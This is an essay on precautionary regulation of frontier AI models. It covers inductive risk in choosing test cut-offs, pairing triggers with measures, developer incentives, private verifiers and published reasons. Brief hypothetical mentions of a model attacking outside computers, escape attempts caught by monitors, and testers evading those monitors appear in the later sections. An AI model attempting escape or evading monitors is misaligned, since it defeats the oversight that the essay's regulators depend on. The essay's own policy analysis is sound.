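Under the Pfizer standard, officials could restrict a frontier model even if expert testers advised against it, but they would have to answer the testers' arguments in technical detail. That would be a good standard for AI if judges enforced it. According to The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle*, the EU's highest court reviewed the evidence only superficially in a later pesticide case, Gowan, and never checked whether the Commission had taken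 the proper steps.

### Values inside the measurements

In Pfizer, the judges assumed that scientists could supply the facts and leave the value judgements to politicians. The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued against this in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

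Suppose that 10% of frontier models are dangerous and that regulators can choose between two cut-offs on a test. The strict cut-off misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. The lax one misses 20% and wrongly flags 5%. Out of 1,000 models, the results are:

| | Strict cut-off | Lax cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe models flagged, out of 900 | 270 | 45 |

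The strict cut-off catches 15 more dangerous models and flags 225 more safe ones. It is therefore better only if missing a dangerous model is more than 15 times as bad as flagging a safe one. Further testing can't settle this, because it depends on how much people value preventing an attack compared with, say, getting a medicine sooner. An engineer who picks a cut-off is making that value judgement, even if she thinks of it as a technical setting.

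Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. For an AI test, the engineer could publish both columns of the table, along with the same figures for every other cut-off, and let an elected official choose the cut-off. Regulators should ask for this, because it takes the most important value judgement away from the engineer.

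Separating the political decision from the technical rules doesn't remove all value judgments from the technical work. The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist has to classify even borderline growths, and one who tends to call them malignant will produce more false alarms. A tester grading a model's half-correct answer about a pathogen is in the same position. Under the limit Douglas sets on values, the tester may ask for less evidence of danger because a miss would be terrible, but she may not mark an answer as dangerous because she dislikes the company.

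The example also depends on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 1% are dangerous, a miss has to be 165 times as bad as a false alarm before the strict cut-off is better. If 30% are, it has to be about four times as bad. Von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, objects to estimating the risk of false alarms in cases like these, because nobody can say how likely the harm is. He would have officials judge the quality of the available information instead. This is a fair objection to using the table to calculate a cut-off, but the table still shows that the choice of cut-off depends on values.

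Values also enter through the choice of baseline. In 1994 a Dutch advisory committee reviewed a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape and found no lasting harm from the spread of its genes, because it used the natural state of the vegetation as its baseline. It could instead have compared the crop with conventional or sustainable farming. Von Schomberg attributes conflicts between European advisory committees to such choices, and hardly at all to disagreement about how likely serious damage was. OpenAI made the same kind of choice when it decided to judge help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021.

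*The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff's study of science advisers to US agencies, found that officials and advisers negotiate where science ends and policy begins. Outsiders have much less say over whatever is classed as science. Jasanoff and two colleagues made a related complaint about the Asilomar meeting. A developer that describes its threshold as a technical matter likewise shields that threshold from outside argument, intentionally or not.

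These critics refute the idea of a value-free risk assessment, but they don't show that scientists and politicians should share one job. The National Research Council had already accepted that assessors make policy choices. Its scheme needs assessors to list those choices so that people outside the laboratory can challenge them.

### Judging a trigger without its measure

A second objection to separation applies even if the scientists report everything perfectly. Suppose that each missed dangerous model causes an average loss of $1 billion, and that acting on a flag would prevent it. If a flag leads to an extra round of containment tests costing $10 million, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, so regulators should use the strict cut-off. If a flag leads to a long pause costing $200 million, a miss costs only five times as much, and the lax cut-off is better, even though the models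 and the test are the same. An official who has to set the trigger before anyone has chosen the measure therefore can't tell which cut-off is better, because the cost of a false alarm is still unknown. This supports Steel's view that the remedy and the evidence should match.

When a severe measure follows automatically from a scientific finding, legislators can end up overriding it, as happened in US food law. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, regulators could not approve a food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after rats on high doses of saccharin developed bladder tumours, the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener. Dieters and diabetics protested. Because the clause did not let officials weigh the benefits, Congress weighed them instead, and within months it blocked the ban and required a warning label. Legislators might likewise block a pause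 that the law ordered whenever a model passed a capability test. Such a law might also put pressure on testers to find that the model had fallen just short, and keeping their work separate from the political decision would no longer protect them from that pressure.

A defender of the Commission's division could reply that a decision to act commits the government only to some response, which could be a research grant or a deliberate choice to do nothing. On that reading, the decision is easy to separate from the technical rules, but it settles very little. If "acting" means restricting a developer, the decision matters much more, but nobody can make it sensibly without knowing what the restriction would be.

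The best solution is to give each measure its own trigger and have the legislature choose the two together as a pair. The political decision then comes first, as the Commission wanted, but it includes the main choice of measures. Regulators can apply the pairs to particular models without asking each time whether society wants precaution.

### Joining analysis with deliberation

In 1996 another National Research Council committee took a different approach in *Understanding Risk*. It was concerned that analysts could do good science and still answer the wrong question, and it proposed an "analytic-deliberative process". Officials, scientists and affected people first decide which questions need answering. Analysts then study those questions and report their findings, and discussing the findings may change the questions.

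For frontier AI, a testing agency might begin by measuring whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Hospital managers might care more about how long the wards could run without their computers. If the wards could run for two days, a slow attack that staff can repair in that time is tolerable, but a fast one that takes a week to repair is not. The testers therefore need a different measurement, which they would probably not have thought of without the managers.

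Deliberation takes time, and well-funded groups can send people to every meeting. Some evidence, such as a model's advice on making a pathogen, is too dangerous to show the participants. Deliberation therefore works much better for designing tests and thresholds before an emergency than for making decisions during one. If a model is already attacking outside computers, someone with authority should stop it before deliberation begins.

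von Schomberg also goes beyond the Commission's two decisions. He divides precaution into seven kinds of deliberation, from broad politics down to the interpretation of evidence. The AI examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | What people decide | Example for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Whether to invoke precaution in a field | Passing a law on frontier models |
| Political | The level of protection | How likely a catastrophe may be |
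| Policy | How to weigh costs and benefits | Whether safety takes priority over growth |
| Policy | The framework and burden of proof | Requiring a licence before training |
| Policy | The type of measure | A test, a release condition or a pause |
| Science and policy | How good the knowledge is | Whether cheating has made a test result useless |
| Science and society | The standard for acceptable harm | Which existing tools to compare a model with |

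In his account, a debate can start at any of these levels and reopen the others, with no hierarchy or fixed sequence among them. For example, when METR could not produce a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, this problem with the quality of the knowledge gave lawmakers a reason to reconsider who should bear the burden of proof.

This account is most useful for AI because it separates two tasks that the Commission did not clearly distinguish. Von Schomberg considers invoking precaution for a whole field, before any law exists, a purely political decision, and applying it to one product under an existing law a different task. The Commission's division therefore works better for frontier AI as a whole than for a single model. A legislature can decide that the field needs precaution and set the level of protection, and an agency can then handle individual models under rules that leave it less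 discretion.

### Where frontier AI mixes the roles

Developers now often set their own thresholds and run many of the tests that show whether they have crossed them. Even an honest developer will tend to choose the wrong cut-off. In the earlier example, suppose that missing a dangerous model harms society 100 times as much as a false alarm. The developer bears all the harm from a false alarm but only 5% of the harm from a miss, which falls mostly on other people. For the developer, a miss is therefore only five times as bad as a false alarm, so it picks the lax cut-off even though the strict one would be better for society.

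Schuett and colleagues separate the question of who should specify a safety requirement from how specific it should be. This distinction is useful here because different people can specify different parts of one requirement. The developer's engineers may be the best people to write the test, since they know the model, but they should not choose the score that triggers a pause.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives a political judgement to people who have technical skills but no political responsibility, and the Pfizer court thought such skills were not a sufficient basis for public authority. The developer also chooses and pays the verifier, so a verifier that weighs benefits generously may get more business. Congress could solve most of the problem by setting the acceptable risk itself and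 asking verifiers only how likely the harm is and how well the safeguards work. The EU's scientific panel is closer to that arrangement because it can raise an alert but not decide what follows.

Officials can misuse the division by ignoring a trigger, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act when a verifier refers a dangerous model, or by inventing one, as critics of the June 2026 suspension believe the department did. An invented trigger is more likely to be challenged in court. Pfizer had lost a product, virginiamycin, and could afford lawyers, whereas a patient who might one day catch a resistant infection would have struggled to challenge a decision to leave it on sale. Any duty to give reasons should therefore also cover decisions not to act.

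### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is for elected bodies to fix the level of protection. A legislature could instruct regulators to treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. That instruction leads to the strict cut-off if 10% of models are dangerous, but to the lax one if 1% are, because the break-even ratio is then 165. Two agencies could therefore follow the same law and reach opposite results because they disagreed about how common dangerous models are. The law would still have given the value judgement to the right people, and the remaining dispute would be about facts. A bigger practical difficulty is that legislators prefer to be vague. The EU treaty requires only a "high" level of protection, so officials have to decide what that means.

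Published reasons limit that discretion. Paskalev (2012) argues in *Taking Reasoning Seriously* that the judges in Pfizer reviewed whether the authorities' conclusions followed from their evidence, without having to decide the science themselves. He adds that officials who state their reasons can be held to them. His example is a genetically modified potato containing a gene for resistance to two antibiotics. The European Food Safety Authority had considered it safe because the resistance was very unlikely to spread to people and the antibiotics were not important in medicine. When the World Health Organization then classed the antibiotics as very important, the authority kept its opinion and claimed that either ground would have been enough. This change in reasoning damaged its credibility and gave five governments an argument to use in court. In 2013 the court annulled the approval on procedural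 grounds.

An AI company that publishes its reasons for restarting a training run makes a similar commitment. If it says that a model is safe because monitors catch every escape attempt, and an outside tester then evades the monitors, the company has to stop the run or publish a new argument. This works only if the reasons are more specific than OpenAI's promise to resume when it was "confident". Some reasons will have to stay secret because they describe how to defeat a safeguard, so a regulator or court needs access to the full version.

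Independent measurement addresses the developer's control over the evidence, which no statement of reasons can fix. The EU went further than the National Research Council advised and created its food authority in 2002 as a body separate from the officials who approve products. The potato case shows that such a body can still defend a weak position. Under EU food law, however, when the authority and another EU body reach different scientific opinions, they must work together to clarify the issue and publish a joint document. AI testers could do the same. If a developer's team and an outside team scored one model differently, officials could learn from a joint statement whether the teams disagreed about the model's behaviour, the scoring or the cut-off. Outsiders have values too, so a regulator should use more than one team.

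Citizens' panels can help with judgements that neither legislators nor testers want to make openly. In these panels, which Denmark began holding in 1987, a small group of ordinary people questions experts over several days and writes recommendations. A panel on AI could consider the 15-to-1 ratio and say how many delayed products it would accept to stop one dangerous model. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976 handled a comparably technical subject. But nobody elects the panel's members, the organisers choose which experts they hear, and people in other countries who face the same risk are not represented. A panel should therefore advise the legislature and leave the decision to it.

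The science and the standards change, so the rules need scheduled revision. Von Schomberg thinks open standards are healthy in a democracy because they invite discussion among citizens. But a standard that may change at any moment deprives developers of stable rules. Revising different parts of the rules on different timetables would reduce this conflict. Testers could update their methods every few months as models improve, and the legislature could reconsider the level of protection every few years. Neither should change the rules for a model already under review, except in an emergency.

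Revision can also make a measure stricter. The ministers who banned virginiamycin in 1998 called the ban an interim measure that they could reconsider as research came in. The EU later extended the policy, and since January 2006 it has barred farmers from using any antibiotic to make animals grow faster.
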